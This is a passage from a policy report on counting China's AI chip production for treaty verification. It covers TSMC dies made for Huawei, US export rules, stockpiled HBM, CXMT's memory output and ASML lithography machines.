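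Counting by die size would have worked better. The Ascend 910B die measures about 666 square millimetres, several times the area of a phone processor, and TSMC had to know the area to print it. A monitor who asked TSMC for all orders of large dies on advanced processes, whatever the label, would have seen these orders, but would also have had to rule out many legitimate server and graphics chips.

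The dies TSMC made for Huawei also undermine any estimate of domestic production based on the machines China has bought, because that method assumes no other source of dies. An estimate of Ascend output from SMIC's equipment alone would have been badly wrong. ChinaTalk counts roughly 600,000 Huawei 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs as "homegrown". Those chips contain 1.9 million dies, fewer than the lowest estimate of what TSMC supplied, so TSMC could in principle have made all of them.

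Taking a chip apart showed who had designed it and which foundry had made the die, information missing from the records. It did not show how many dies there were, but once analysts had matched the die to a design, TSMC could look up how many it had shipped. This did not require China's consent, because Huawei sells Ascends to many companies and outsiders could get samples. Outsiders would have much less chance of getting samples if a government kept its chips inside its own guarded data centres.

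The discovery also came late. According to the officials who spoke to CSIS, all of the dies were already with Huawei.

### Why American law applies in a Taiwanese factory

The dies went from Taiwan to China. American law applies to this trade through the foreign direct product rule, which subjects certain foreign-made goods to American export licensing if their makers relied on particular American technology.

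A chip qualifies if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major piece of equipment in that plant, is such a product. TSMC's production lines contain American machines for depositing, etching and inspecting layers, and the bureau holds that nobody can produce advanced chips without American technology, software and tools. In effect, the rule covers every advanced chip TSMC makes.

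Whether TSMC needs a licence depends on the chip and the customer. Since October 2022 it has needed one to send China any chip above a set performance threshold. Stricter versions of the rule apply to certain companies on the Entity List, including Huawei, and cover items that would be legal to sell to other customers.

The United States has no inspectors stationed in TSMC's factories. The rule works because TSMC would risk losing its American customers and its supply of American machines by breaking it. SMIC has already lost most of what Washington could take away. According to CSIS, SMIC's 7-nanometre production on American equipment is already illegal under American law, yet SMIC continues it, often with the Chinese government's support. A rule of this kind can therefore obtain records from a foundry that wants to keep doing business with the United States, but not from one like SMIC in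 China, the state that a treaty would most need to check.

### What the Foundry Due Diligence Rule requires

The bureau had already tried to help foundries spot disguised AI chips. In October 2023 it published a "red flag" warning that a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM probably needed a licence, whatever the customer claimed. This missed some chips that have fewer transistors but are still powerful enough to need a licence. Also, a foundry that ships bare dies for someone else to package may never learn how many end up in the product, or whether it contains HBM.

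Under the 2025 rule, the bureau instead presumes that a logic chip is an AI chip for data centres if it is made on a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or finer, or if it has the non-flat transistors that modern processes produce. The presumption applies when a foundry or packaging company wants to export the chip or pass it to someone in the same country. Unless the company can rebut the presumption, it must apply for a licence, even if the chip is going to a friendly country.

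One way to rebut it is to show that the designer is trustworthy. The rule names 33 approved designers that US agencies have vetted, including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Apple and Qualcomm. Other designers can qualify as "authorised" if they are headquartered in Taiwan or a country on the bureau's list, which is mostly American allies. They cannot be located in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or have a parent company based there. They must also give the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry passes to the bureau.

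A chip may still qualify if its designer doesn't. The foundry can package it outside China and the other excluded places and attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. One of 24 approved packaging companies, such as Amkor, ASE or Samsung, can also package it and attest to the same thing. For products without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

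The rule defines an approximate transistor count as the area of the die multiplied by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, summed over the dies in the package. The foundry knows both numbers for each die it makes, so nobody has to count transistors or trust the designer's figure. A designer could understate how fast a chip is but could not hide the die's size from the company that makes it.

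Foundries must also report to the bureau every quarter on each authorised designer they made presumed AI chips for, giving product names, quantities and a completed vetting form. The form's questions include whether the customer appears on a US screening list, whether the final destination is a freight-forwarding firm, and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. If a "yes" remains unresolved, the foundry must investigate before going ahead.

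These reports come close to what production accounting needs, since they give a government quantities from a Taiwanese factory every three months. But they leave out the approved designers, so TSMC does not have to report what it makes for Nvidia, Google, AMD or Amazon, which together account for most AI chips. The bureau can impose reports on an approved designer that raises security concerns. It wrote the rule to find suspicious customers, and counting all the world's AI chips would require a different rule.

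### Would it have stopped the original orders?

Sophgo's orders were for 7-nanometre chips, so the presumption would have applied. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have become an approved or authorised designer, so the chips could have been cleared only on their transistor count, which had a limit of 30 billion. A die of 666 square millimetres exceeds that limit if the process fits more than about 45 million transistors into each square millimetre, and TSMC's 7-nanometre process can fit roughly twice that. The approximate count would have been around 60 billion for a single die and double that for a 910C, so no honest packaging company could have cleared either.

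TSMC would therefore have had to apply for a licence to send a very large number of AI-sized dies to a Chinese company, and the bureau would almost certainly have refused. The 2023 warning sign was easier to miss, because it required HBM as well as transistors, and a bare die has no HBM attached.

In *DeepSeek*, his testimony to a US congressional committee, Allen (2025) called the new arrangement a white-list system and judged that it would probably make it impossible for Chinese AI firms to get chips above the limits from TSMC, even through complicated chains of shell companies. In his CSIS study, however, Allen warns that an approved designer might be tempted by the money to order chips on Huawei's behalf. The presumption would not apply to that designer's orders, so neither the transistor test nor the quarterly reports would catch them.

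A front company in an allied country seems a more likely route. If it hid its Chinese ownership, it could claim authorised status without the US government vetting it first. TSMC would have to complete the vetting form and report the quantities, which might expose the scheme, but the ownership check would still rely largely on the company's own account. Huawei's original scheme exploited the same weakness. The rule has made it only somewhat harder to hide the real buyer, though it has made lying about the chip itself much harder.

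### Enforcement, and what Taiwan does

The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from the end of that month. It is still in force in October 2026, but its strictest part has been postponed. From 13 April 2026, designers were to count as authorised only if they had a pending application for approved status, and then only for 180 days. Days before that deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December 2026. Designers from eligible countries can therefore keep using TSMC without prior vetting until the end of the year, and those that apply in time may stay authorised for up to 180 days more.

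How well the bureau enforces the rule is harder to tell from outside. When CSIS looked at it in early 2025, the bureau had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to police all American exports with possible military uses. In April 2025 Patel and colleagues mentioned a rumour, which they could not verify, that Huawei was still receiving TSMC wafers through another company. By September they believed Huawei was using shell companies to have TSMC make its server processors, on a 5-nanometre process more advanced than the Ascend's, and the switch chips that connect Ascends to one another.

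If they are right, the Foundry Due Diligence Rule may not have been much of an obstacle. A server processor or switch chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors can pass the test if an approved company packages it. The Entity List would still make it illegal to sell the chip to Huawei, but the foundry would have to realise that Huawei was the buyer. These are not AI chips, so they would not appear in a count of H100e, but they still affect it because every wafer that TSMC makes for Huawei leaves SMIC another wafer for Ascend dies.

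Taiwan has its own export controls, including a list of foreign organisations that Taiwanese companies may not supply with strategic goods without a government permit. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to the list in June 2025. This made sales to Huawei subject to Taiwanese as well as American law, and Taiwan's police and courts can reach TSMC's managers far more easily than American ones can. Listing Huawei earlier would not have stopped the Sophgo orders, however, because the order forms did not mention Huawei.

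A treaty would require a larger role for Taiwan, because TSMC's reports under the American rule go only to Washington. Taiwan has the legal authority to collect and check figures itself, but China does not recognise Taiwan's government, so agreeing on a body to receive them would be difficult.

### Chinese designs at foreign factories since the rule

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chinese firms are banned from using foreign factories such as TSMC to make advanced AI chips, which forces all Chinese AI chip production into China. Foreign factories can still make other Chinese designs, and TSMC openly makes phone processors for the Chinese companies Oppo and Xiaomi. Patel and colleagues argue that this helps Huawei indirectly, because other Chinese phone makers can meet demand with TSMC chips while SMIC shifts more of its capacity to AI.

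There is no published count of the AI dies that foreign factories have made for Chinese designers since January 2025. Sales of finished chips give a rough upper limit for designers other than Huawei. ChinaTalk estimates that nine of them, led by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, have sold a total of about 1.2 million AI chips, equal to about 204,000 H100e. It does not say which foundries made the chips, and some were sold before the rule. Even if foreign factories made all of them, the total would be about a third of the lowest estimate for Huawei's TSMC dies.

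That limit covers only finished chips that companies have sold. It would not include dies stored in a warehouse while waiting for memory or packaging, and Huawei kept a large part of its TSMC dies in that state for a year or more.

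## High-bandwidth memory stockpiled before the 2024 controls

Huawei needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to turn TSMC's dies into AI chips, and it bought most of that memory abroad too. By the most widely repeated estimate, Chinese companies have acquired 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, more than half of them in the last month before an American ban took effect. Samsung, the main seller, should know exactly how many it shipped. The stockpile is therefore a good test of whether old sales records can establish how much a state held when monitoring began.

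### A ceiling on chip output

HBM is a good component to count because few companies make it. According to Grunewald and Akula's *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make 97% of the wafers that go into it. They ship finished stacks to a packaging firm, so each stack changes hands as a separate item before it becomes part of a chip. HBM also accounts for about half the cost of producing an AI chip, which gives buyer and seller good reason to keep careful records.

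Each chip design uses a fixed number of memory stacks. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight, so a company with 8 million stacks can make at most one million 910Cs, however many logic dies it has.

This ceiling does not apply to every AI chip. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) points out that chips for running finished models can use cheaper memory, the kind found in phones. Patel and colleagues consider such memory too slow for training the leading language models or serving them to many users. A designer could also put fewer stacks on each chip. Since H100e ignores memory, halving the stacks per chip would double the H100e that a stockpile could support, though the chips would be slower in practice. Sellers can also hide HBM in other products, for example by attaching it loosely to a simple processor so that the buyer can remove it. A monitor therefore has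 to count HBM that leaves the factory in any form.

### The 13 million stacks

On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on sales of advanced HBM to China and gave companies until 31 December to comply fully. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied China with 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them between those two dates. Other suppliers and routes bring the estimated total to 13 million.

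Grunewald and Akula, who study export controls, reach the same total with a different calculation. They add 6 million stacks that Huawei and Baidu bought from Samsung before the announcement to the 7 million in the gap. This would make Samsung the source of all 13 million, yet they also say that Huawei uses some HBM from SK Hynix. The two accounts differ by 1.6 million in the number of stacks from Samsung, enough for 200,000 910Cs. Both also give 1.6 million as the number of 910Cs the stockpile could make, so they may well draw on the same research, which makes their agreement on the total weak confirmation.

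Some separate evidence suggests that the buying was heavy. The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM* relayed a source's claim in August 2024 that the purchases had begun early that year, and that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM sales in the first half. Epoch AI estimated that the HBM it could not assign to the four large American designers rose to about 38% of world supply, by value, in the last quarter of 2024. Epoch treats this remainder with caution, especially for single quarters, so the figure supports the timing of the rush but cannot confirm the number of stacks.

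Other sources measure the stockpile in years of production. IFP says Huawei stored more than a year's worth. TrendForce, citing CSIS, reports that Huawei internally assessed its stockpile at one year's supply and may have bought much of the memory from Samsung through shell companies. Neither says how many chips Huawei planned to make in that year. If it planned to make the 805,000 that Patel and colleagues expected for 2025, with eight stacks each, a year's supply would be 6.4 million stacks, about half of the 13 million. Baidu and other companies may hold some of the rest.

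### From stacks to chips

At eight stacks per chip, 13 million stacks are enough for 1.625 million 910Cs. If packaging succeeds for only 75% of them, as industry sources told CSIS, and the memory on the failed chips is lost, the number falls to about 1.2 million. At ChinaTalk's rate of 0.77 H100e per chip, that is about 940,000 H100e.

The 2.9 million dies from TSMC would have been enough for up to 1.45 million 910Cs before packaging losses, so the die and memory stockpiles could have supplied roughly the same number of chips. IFP estimates about one million 910Cs because it starts from two million dies, which would run out before the memory did.

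How long the memory lasts depends on how many chips Huawei makes, and estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four. American officials estimated no more than about 200,000, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee on competition with China. The Council on Foreign Relations cites people familiar with Huawei's plans who expected 300,000 to 400,000. It also says that SemiAnalysis, the firm where Patel works, estimated 200,000 to 300,000, but the firm's own article gives a similar range for 2026 and 805,000 for 2025. *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, on the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026.

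| Chips made per year | Basis | Years of supply, no packaging losses | Years of supply, 25% losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | US officials, 2025 | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| 300,000 to 400,000 | People familiar with Huawei's plans, 2025 | 4.1 to 5.4 | 3.0 to 4.1 |
| 600,000 | Bloomberg's sources, 2026 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 805,000 | Patel and colleagues, 2025 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The table counts every chip as a 910C and allocates all the memory to Huawei. At the rate planned for 2026, the full stockpile would last between two and three years.

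Patel and colleagues expected China to use up its foreign HBM by the end of 2025. By their figures, about 1.3 million chips shipped in 2024 and 2025. If each chip used eight stacks and a quarter of chips failed in packaging, production would have used 14 million stacks, slightly more than the whole stockpile. But more than half the 2024 chips were single-die 910Bs. If a 910B needs half the memory of a 910C, production over the two years would have used about 10.5 million stacks and left 2.5 million, enough for about 180,000 H100e after packaging losses.

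By late 2026 China was clearly short of HBM. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reports that Chinese chipmakers are paying several times the normal price for it through unofficial channels, and that Huawei and three other designers have raised their chip prices by 20% to 50%. These price rises suggest that the stockpile has mostly gone, but they don't prove it, because demand has also grown and a company or ministry could be causing the shortage by saving memory for later.

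### Buying ahead of the rule

Chinese companies had plenty of warning about the controls. IFP says the plans leaked nearly six months before December 2024, and Grunewald and Akula count nine months of signals from the US government. The announcement then gave buyers a firm deadline one month away. The ban sharply cut later sales, but the stockpile was at or near its largest when the ban took effect.

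A treaty would probably give more warning than the 2024 controls did. Grunewald and Akula recommend announcing future controls with as little notice as possible, even if that means less agreement among allies. The United States can do that with its own export rules, but parties to a treaty cannot surprise one another, because the state that wants to stockpile takes part in the negotiations, which might last for years. If monitors start counting on the day the treaty takes effect, they will start just after the heaviest buying.

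However, stockpiling also requires a seller with spare supply. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung had HBM to spare in 2024 because it had failed to win a place in the supply chain for Western AI chips. Supply has since tightened. The House Select Committee on the CCP reports that all three makers have warned that demand in 2026 exceeds supply, and Tom's Hardware notes that some of SK Hynix's customers are accepting shorter stacks to get more of them from the same capacity. Anyone trying to buy 7 million stacks in a month today would have to outbid the suppliers of Nvidia and Google, so stockpiling before a treaty would be much easier during a glut.

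Negotiators could also extend the count to past shipments. If Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron disclosed every shipment to Chinese buyers since 2022, say, a monitor could replace the estimate of 13 million with a recorded number. Old records are more useful for tracking stockpiled memory than installed chips, because memory in storage does not wear out with use. To work out how much is left, the monitor would still need to know how many chips Huawei had made and how many had failed in packaging.

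The records also would not show where the memory is. A stack is about a centimetre across and less than a millimetre thick, so millions would fit in a small room, with no cooling plant or power line for a satellite to spot. Invoices list only the first buyer, and Patel and colleagues say that Samsung's Chinese customers passed their stock on to Huawei. As with the Sophgo orders, not knowing the location matters little for a cap on China's total but a great deal for finding a hidden packaging line.

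### CXMT and the end of the ceiling

Foreign shipments limit China's AI chip output only while China cannot make HBM itself. Its best hope of doing so is CXMT, the country's largest DRAM maker. In August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation that accounts for most HBM revenue today. At the end of October, according to The Standard, CXMT had sent samples to several chip designers and expected to start limited production within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its stacks worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests CXMT's stacks performed more like the previous generation.

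Earlier forecasts for 2026 now look too high. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Grunewald and Akula expected Chinese firms to make enough HBM for about 600,000 chips comparable to an H100, though they called this estimate highly uncertain. In November, Tom's Hardware found that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume.

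CXMT has had little commercial reason to expand HBM production quickly. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that at the end of 2025 it used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM and currently earns a higher margin. The company's prospectus for its 2026 stock market listing does not mention HBM. But state investors own more than 30% of CXMT, and Wang and colleagues expect government pressure to raise HBM production to about 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 55,000 a year later.

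As a rough estimate, suppose a wafer holds 500 memory dies, a stack needs eight, and a quarter of the possible stacks work. Each wafer would then yield about 16 working stacks. At 30,000 wafers a month, CXMT would make nearly 6 million stacks a year, enough for some 700,000 910Cs before packaging losses. That is over 40% as many chips as the whole foreign stockpile could support.

Supplier states would not see this production directly. A ceiling based on CXMT's total capacity would be too high to constrain anyone, because the company can move wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM once it has the extra equipment. Patel and colleagues think China could make tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafers.

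Outsiders already cannot trace some Chinese HBM. In March 2026 Huawei launched the Atlas 350, a card whose Ascend 950PR chip carries 112 gigabytes of HBM. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei says it designs this memory itself but does not say who makes it. As with the TSMC dies, taking a card apart might identify the factory but not how much it makes.

### South Korea's position

Two of the three main HBM makers are South Korean, so a count would depend heavily on the South Korean government. South Korea has its own licensing system for strategic goods, under its Foreign Trade Act. But American law cut off Samsung's HBM sales to China, and it applies to Samsung in the same way that it applies to TSMC. More recently, Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* cited a report that Samsung had halted some shipments of contract-made chips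 to Chinese customers after a new American rule, while it waited for licences.

The United States also has leverage over Samsung and SK Hynix through their factories in China, which use American equipment. In 2025 the Commerce Department revoked the authorisations that had let the two companies equip these plants without individual licences. The Standard's *SK Hynix conditions new US factory on more US chip equipment exports* reports that the department now intends to license what the plants need to keep running, but not equipment to expand or upgrade them. The department's 2026 licence for SK Hynix's plant in Dalian limited the quantity of equipment.

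SK Hynix wants a US licence to fill empty factory space at Dalian, and has tied the request to its plan to spend about $45 billion on two plants in New York State. According to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a senior Commerce official continues to refuse the request, though the department has not formally denied the licence. The two sides are still negotiating a 2027 licence for maintaining the Dalian plant. Dalian makes storage memory, not HBM, so a count of AI chips would not include its output. But Washington could offer the licences in return for shipment records. China has leverage too, because it could put pressure on the owners of plants on its territory if Seoul handed over figures on Chinese buyers.

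South Korea's commercial interests have shifted since 2024, when Samsung had a large Chinese market for HBM and few other customers. Wang and colleagues now expect the memory makers to be less willing to risk breaking the rules for China, because they can sell everything they make elsewhere. Wang and colleagues nevertheless believe that some Chinese companies still obtain HBM3 through foreign offices or partners in third countries. Seoul also has reason to slow CXMT down, and Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to it.

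Samsung's past sales are more awkward to disclose. If it sold memory to shell companies acting for Huawei, sharing its 2024 sales records could expose it to the kind of penalty that TSMC faced over Sophgo. Samsung would probably want the United States to promise not to use the figures against it, but the bureau that would have to keep that promise also enforces the export rules.

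## Lithography machines and China's own chip factories

The logic dies that SMIC makes for Huawei never leave China, so no foreign company or customs service has a record of them. But the machines that print them came from abroad. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML machines already installed in Chinese factories produce every advanced chip that China makes.

The relevant machines are immersion DUV scanners, which hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer so they can print finer patterns than dry machines. By exposing the same layer of a chip several times, a factory can use them to make 7-nanometre chips without EUV. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML expects to ship about 130 of them worldwide in 2026. A monitor could count 130 machines a year far more easily than millions of chips, and the Dutch government could find out who bought each one. It is much harder to work out how many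 AI chips the machines then make.

### From machines to wafers

A short multiplication turns a count of machines into an estimate of chips:

AI chips a year = machines × wafers each can process in a year × share of wafers used for AI dies × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

ASML's records would show the number of machines, and its specifications would help estimate their speed. Analysts can measure the dies by taking a chip apart. Only the factory knows its yield (the share of dies that work) and how it divides its wafers among products.

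Suppose, for illustration, that a scanner makes 100,000 exposures a month and a 7-nanometre wafer needs 50. One scanner could then handle 2,000 wafers a month, and 30 scanners could handle 60,000. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC's total capacity at 7 nanometres and finer will be 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025.

Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, by one estimate reported in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. On the same assumptions, 340 machines working only on 7-nanometre wafers could handle 680,000 a month, 11 times SMIC's estimated capacity, and a ceiling that high would hardly constrain anyone. Most of the machines make other chips, since China produces about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, used in cars and consumer electronics, and its memory makers need DUV machines too.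 But many could switch to 7-nanometre wafers. Patel and colleagues say that the NXT:1980, an immersion model ASML may still sell to China, can do 7-nanometre work.

A 7-nanometre production line needs advanced etching, deposition and inspection tools as well as lithography scanners. If any of these tools is scarcer than the scanners, counting it would lower the estimated ceiling on chip output.

### What a 7-nanometre line could make

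SMIC's estimated wafer output is a more useful starting point for the calculation than China's lithography machines. The result depends heavily on the chip's design. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while its 2026 successor, the Ascend 950, uses two of about 400. A standard 300-millimetre wafer fits about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones, excluding incomplete dies at the edge.

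Smaller dies also have a better yield, because each one is less likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives the example of a process in which 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The same formula gives about 18% for the 910C's die and 35% for the 950's. Both are close to reported figures. CSIS's sources said that about one in five of SMIC's Ascend dies worked fully, and industry insiders quoted in the Hindustan Times put the yield of advanced chips made on older machines at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%.

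On these numbers, one wafer yields enough working dies for about 7 chips of the 910C design or 25 of the 950. A 950 has half the peak speed of an H100 and a 910C counts as 0.77 H100e, so the wafer produces more than twice as many H100e with the newer design. A monitor who knew exactly how many wafers SMIC had made, but not that Huawei had changed the die, would underestimate the H100e produced by more than half.

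The next table shows how many Ascend 950s SMIC could make in a year from 60,000 advanced wafers a month, before packaging losses.

| Share of wafers used for Ascend | 20% yield | 40% yield | 80% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 million | 1.0 million | 2.1 million |
| 10% | 1.0 million | 2.1 million | 4.1 million |
| 30% | 3.1 million | 6.2 million | 12.4 million |

The largest figure is 24 times the smallest, although all of them assume the same number of machines and wafers. Reportedly, 75% of 910C chips survive packaging. At that rate, a 10% share at 40% yield gives about 1.5 million finished chips, and so does a 5% share at 80% yield. Even an accurate count of finished chips would therefore not show how many SMIC could make if it tried.

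Ascend's share of SMIC's advanced wafers and the yield could both change quickly. Patel and colleagues explain that SMIC gives Ascend a fairly small share because phone processors are smaller and make better business sense. A government order could raise that share within months without changing anything outside the factory. Yield improves with practice, and SMIC has put its best engineers on improving it.

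### The machines China holds

The figure of 340 machines is more than double that at the end of 2023. It probably covers only immersion machines, since ASML's head of China told TMTPost (2023) that the country had almost 1,400 ASML machines of all kinds. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese firms bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are thought to be running. ASML could give a monitor the exact number of each model.

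Without ASML's records, mistakes are easy to make. Tom's Hardware had to correct the headline of *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023). ASML explained that 600 was the number of machines it wanted to be able to build each year for the whole world, and that a mistranslation had turned it into a forecast for China.

Most of the buying took place while Western governments were tightening controls, because the controls applied to particular Chinese companies and others could still buy. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. The committee's earlier investigation, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, found that most of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024 went to China. China's share has since fallen. It provided a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and ASML expects about 20% this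 year.

Some of the machines may not be in use yet. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion. Uninstalled machines count towards the ceiling but make no chips, and a factory that looks small today may already have bought what it needs to grow.

### Dutch licences and the American bill

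The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019 and extended the restrictions to the best DUV machines in 2023. In January 2024 ASML told investors that it did not expect licences for its immersion models from the NXT:2000 upwards, as Mint's *US-China tech war* reports. Two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, needed American licences until September 2024, when the Dutch government updated its own controls and took over the licensing, according to ASML statements cited in Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter. The Dutch government therefore decides whether ASML may ship the scanners that matter most for China's 7-nanometre production.

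The main threat to this arrangement in 2026 has been the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April. It would give the Netherlands and Japan a fixed period to match American restrictions on chipmaking tools, which the Senate's version set at 150 days and the House's at 240. If they refused, the United States would apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology. The bill would cover nearly all immersion machines and, in its original form, end the servicing of machines already installed.

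Dutch ministers had gone to Washington twice by June to discuss the bill. *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026) describes the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as mainly irritated afterwards. The government formally rejected the bill in November. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that Sjoerdsma told parliament the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". The government says it prefers to judge exports case by case.

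By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the final text requires ASML to get American permission for servicing, which an earlier version banned outright. Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December.

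Counting machines would burden the Netherlands less than banning their sale. Case-by-case licensing already creates a record of each machine, its buyer and its intended use. ASML could supply the same details for machines sold before licensing began. But the company would be giving its customers' secrets to a foreign party, and Beijing might punish it. Under Chinese decrees from 2026, a foreign firm risks severe punishment if it drops a contract because another country's sanctions require it to, and Beijing could treat sharing records the same way.

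### Would a service ban stop the machines?

Scanners need regular repairs, spare parts and software updates, many of which come from ASML. Supporters of the MATCH Act see this dependence as a way to limit machines that China already owns. IO+ reports that yields at Chinese factories would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. In the table above, a fall in yield from 40% to 20% would halve the output.

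Others doubt that a ban would have this effect. Chinese factories have already improved older ASML machines with second-hand parts and outside engineers, well enough to sustain 7-nanometre production, according to a Financial Times report that the House Select Committee on the CCP cites. If they can upgrade a scanner without ASML, they can probably do much of its routine maintenance too, at least while they have parts. Critics quoted by IO+ say that chipmakers cut off from ASML could take their scanners apart and copy them. A pseudonymous lithography expert, Lithos Graphein, told the Hindustan Times that the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that wants to make its own lithography machines. Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff and study the machines' data.

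The disagreement is partly about time horizons. Yields could fall for a year or two and then recover as Chinese engineers learned. That would be useful to a government trying to delay China, but much less useful under a treaty meant to last decades.

If a ban made ASML's service engineers leave China's factories, outsiders would also lose their most regular view of Chinese production. The engineers can see where a machine is and whether it is running, and they may notice if its owner has moved it. American officials have no comparable access. The House committee quotes a letter in which members of Congress wrote that visits to check exported tools need advance permission from the Chinese authorities, can take weeks or months to arrange, and take place under escort by Chinese security staff.

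### Estimates of Huawei's output

Outsiders can't see SMIC's yield or how it allocates wafers, so most analysts estimate Huawei's output from its memory supply. Epoch AI adds up the chips that each source of memory could support in 2026 and gets 1.5 million Ascends, equivalent to 880,000 H100e. The total consists of 750,000 950PRs, which use slower memory, 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and 320,000 of the faster 950DTs, of which 240,000 use Chinese HBM and 80,000 use smuggled HBM.

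The Council on Foreign Relations takes the highest public estimates for 2025 and assumes that production then grows, and it also gives an aggressive scenario with double the numbers. *AI and the American Dream*, Feith's (2026) testimony to a Senate committee, quotes IFP's estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026. At the speeds Epoch gives, one B300 equals 6.75 Ascend 950s, so IFP's range equals about 420,000 to 1.1 million 950s.

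| Source | Ascends in 2025 | Ascends in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US officials | 200,000 | – |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 300,000, if only Chinese HBM is available |
| Council on Foreign Relations, median | 400,000 | 1 million |
| Council on Foreign Relations, aggressive | 800,000 | 2 million |
| IFP, quoted by Feith | – | 420,000 to 1.1 million (as 950s) |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

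The two estimates of about 800,000 for 2025 aren't fully independent, because Epoch relies on SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, for important figures on memory. Epoch also points out that its 2026 figure matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship. That is better support, though companies can miss their own targets.

The highest forecast for 2026 is nearly seven times the lowest, partly because the forecasts were made at different times. Patel and colleagues' forecast, from September 2025, did not allow for chips with slower memory. Huawei has since launched the 950PR, which is designed for the stage of running a model that depends least on memory speed and makes up half of Epoch's total. Huawei calls the chip's memory HBM, but Epoch thinks it is closer to the kind used in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows it too far from the logic dies for HBM.

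Outsiders disagree even more about the factories. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC would make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for a million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs. The House committee says that SMIC has yet to make advanced logic chips in volume. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that TSMC may have made the vast majority of Huawei's 910Bs and 910Cs, and SMIC few or none. Its evidence is that the 950 is less powerful than the 910C, which may mean that SMIC cannot make the 910C at scale. Epoch attributes the drop in power to a choice of smaller dies to improve yield. Both explanations imply that SMIC was struggling with large dies, but neither includes a number.

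The gap between the limits also shows how much output depends on memory. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei would have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, instead of 300,000, if it could have got HBM for every die. Once China makes enough HBM, outsiders will have to estimate output from the factory's wafers and yield, which they know least about. Cambricon's target of 500,000 AI chips in 2026 could provide evidence of SMIC's capacity, but only after the chips are made. James notes in Tom's Hardware that meeting the target would prove SMIC can make far more AI silicon than most people think.

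Epoch's estimates for Nvidia's chips usually have a margin of a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Informed analysts' estimates for Huawei's chips differ by several times that, which is probably a fair indication of how much outsiders can learn without entering a Chinese factory. The gap between the bottom of IFP's range and Epoch's estimate is about 670,000 H100e, enough for three simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^27 FLOP at a third of peak speed.

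### Chinese lithography machines

Dutch records will matter less as China learns to make its own scanners. A state-backed company in Shanghai has started mass-producing immersion DUV machines, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026). The company planned to make about 5 in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as the first customers. Some critical parts still come from Japan, so the Japanese government could in principle count those parts instead.

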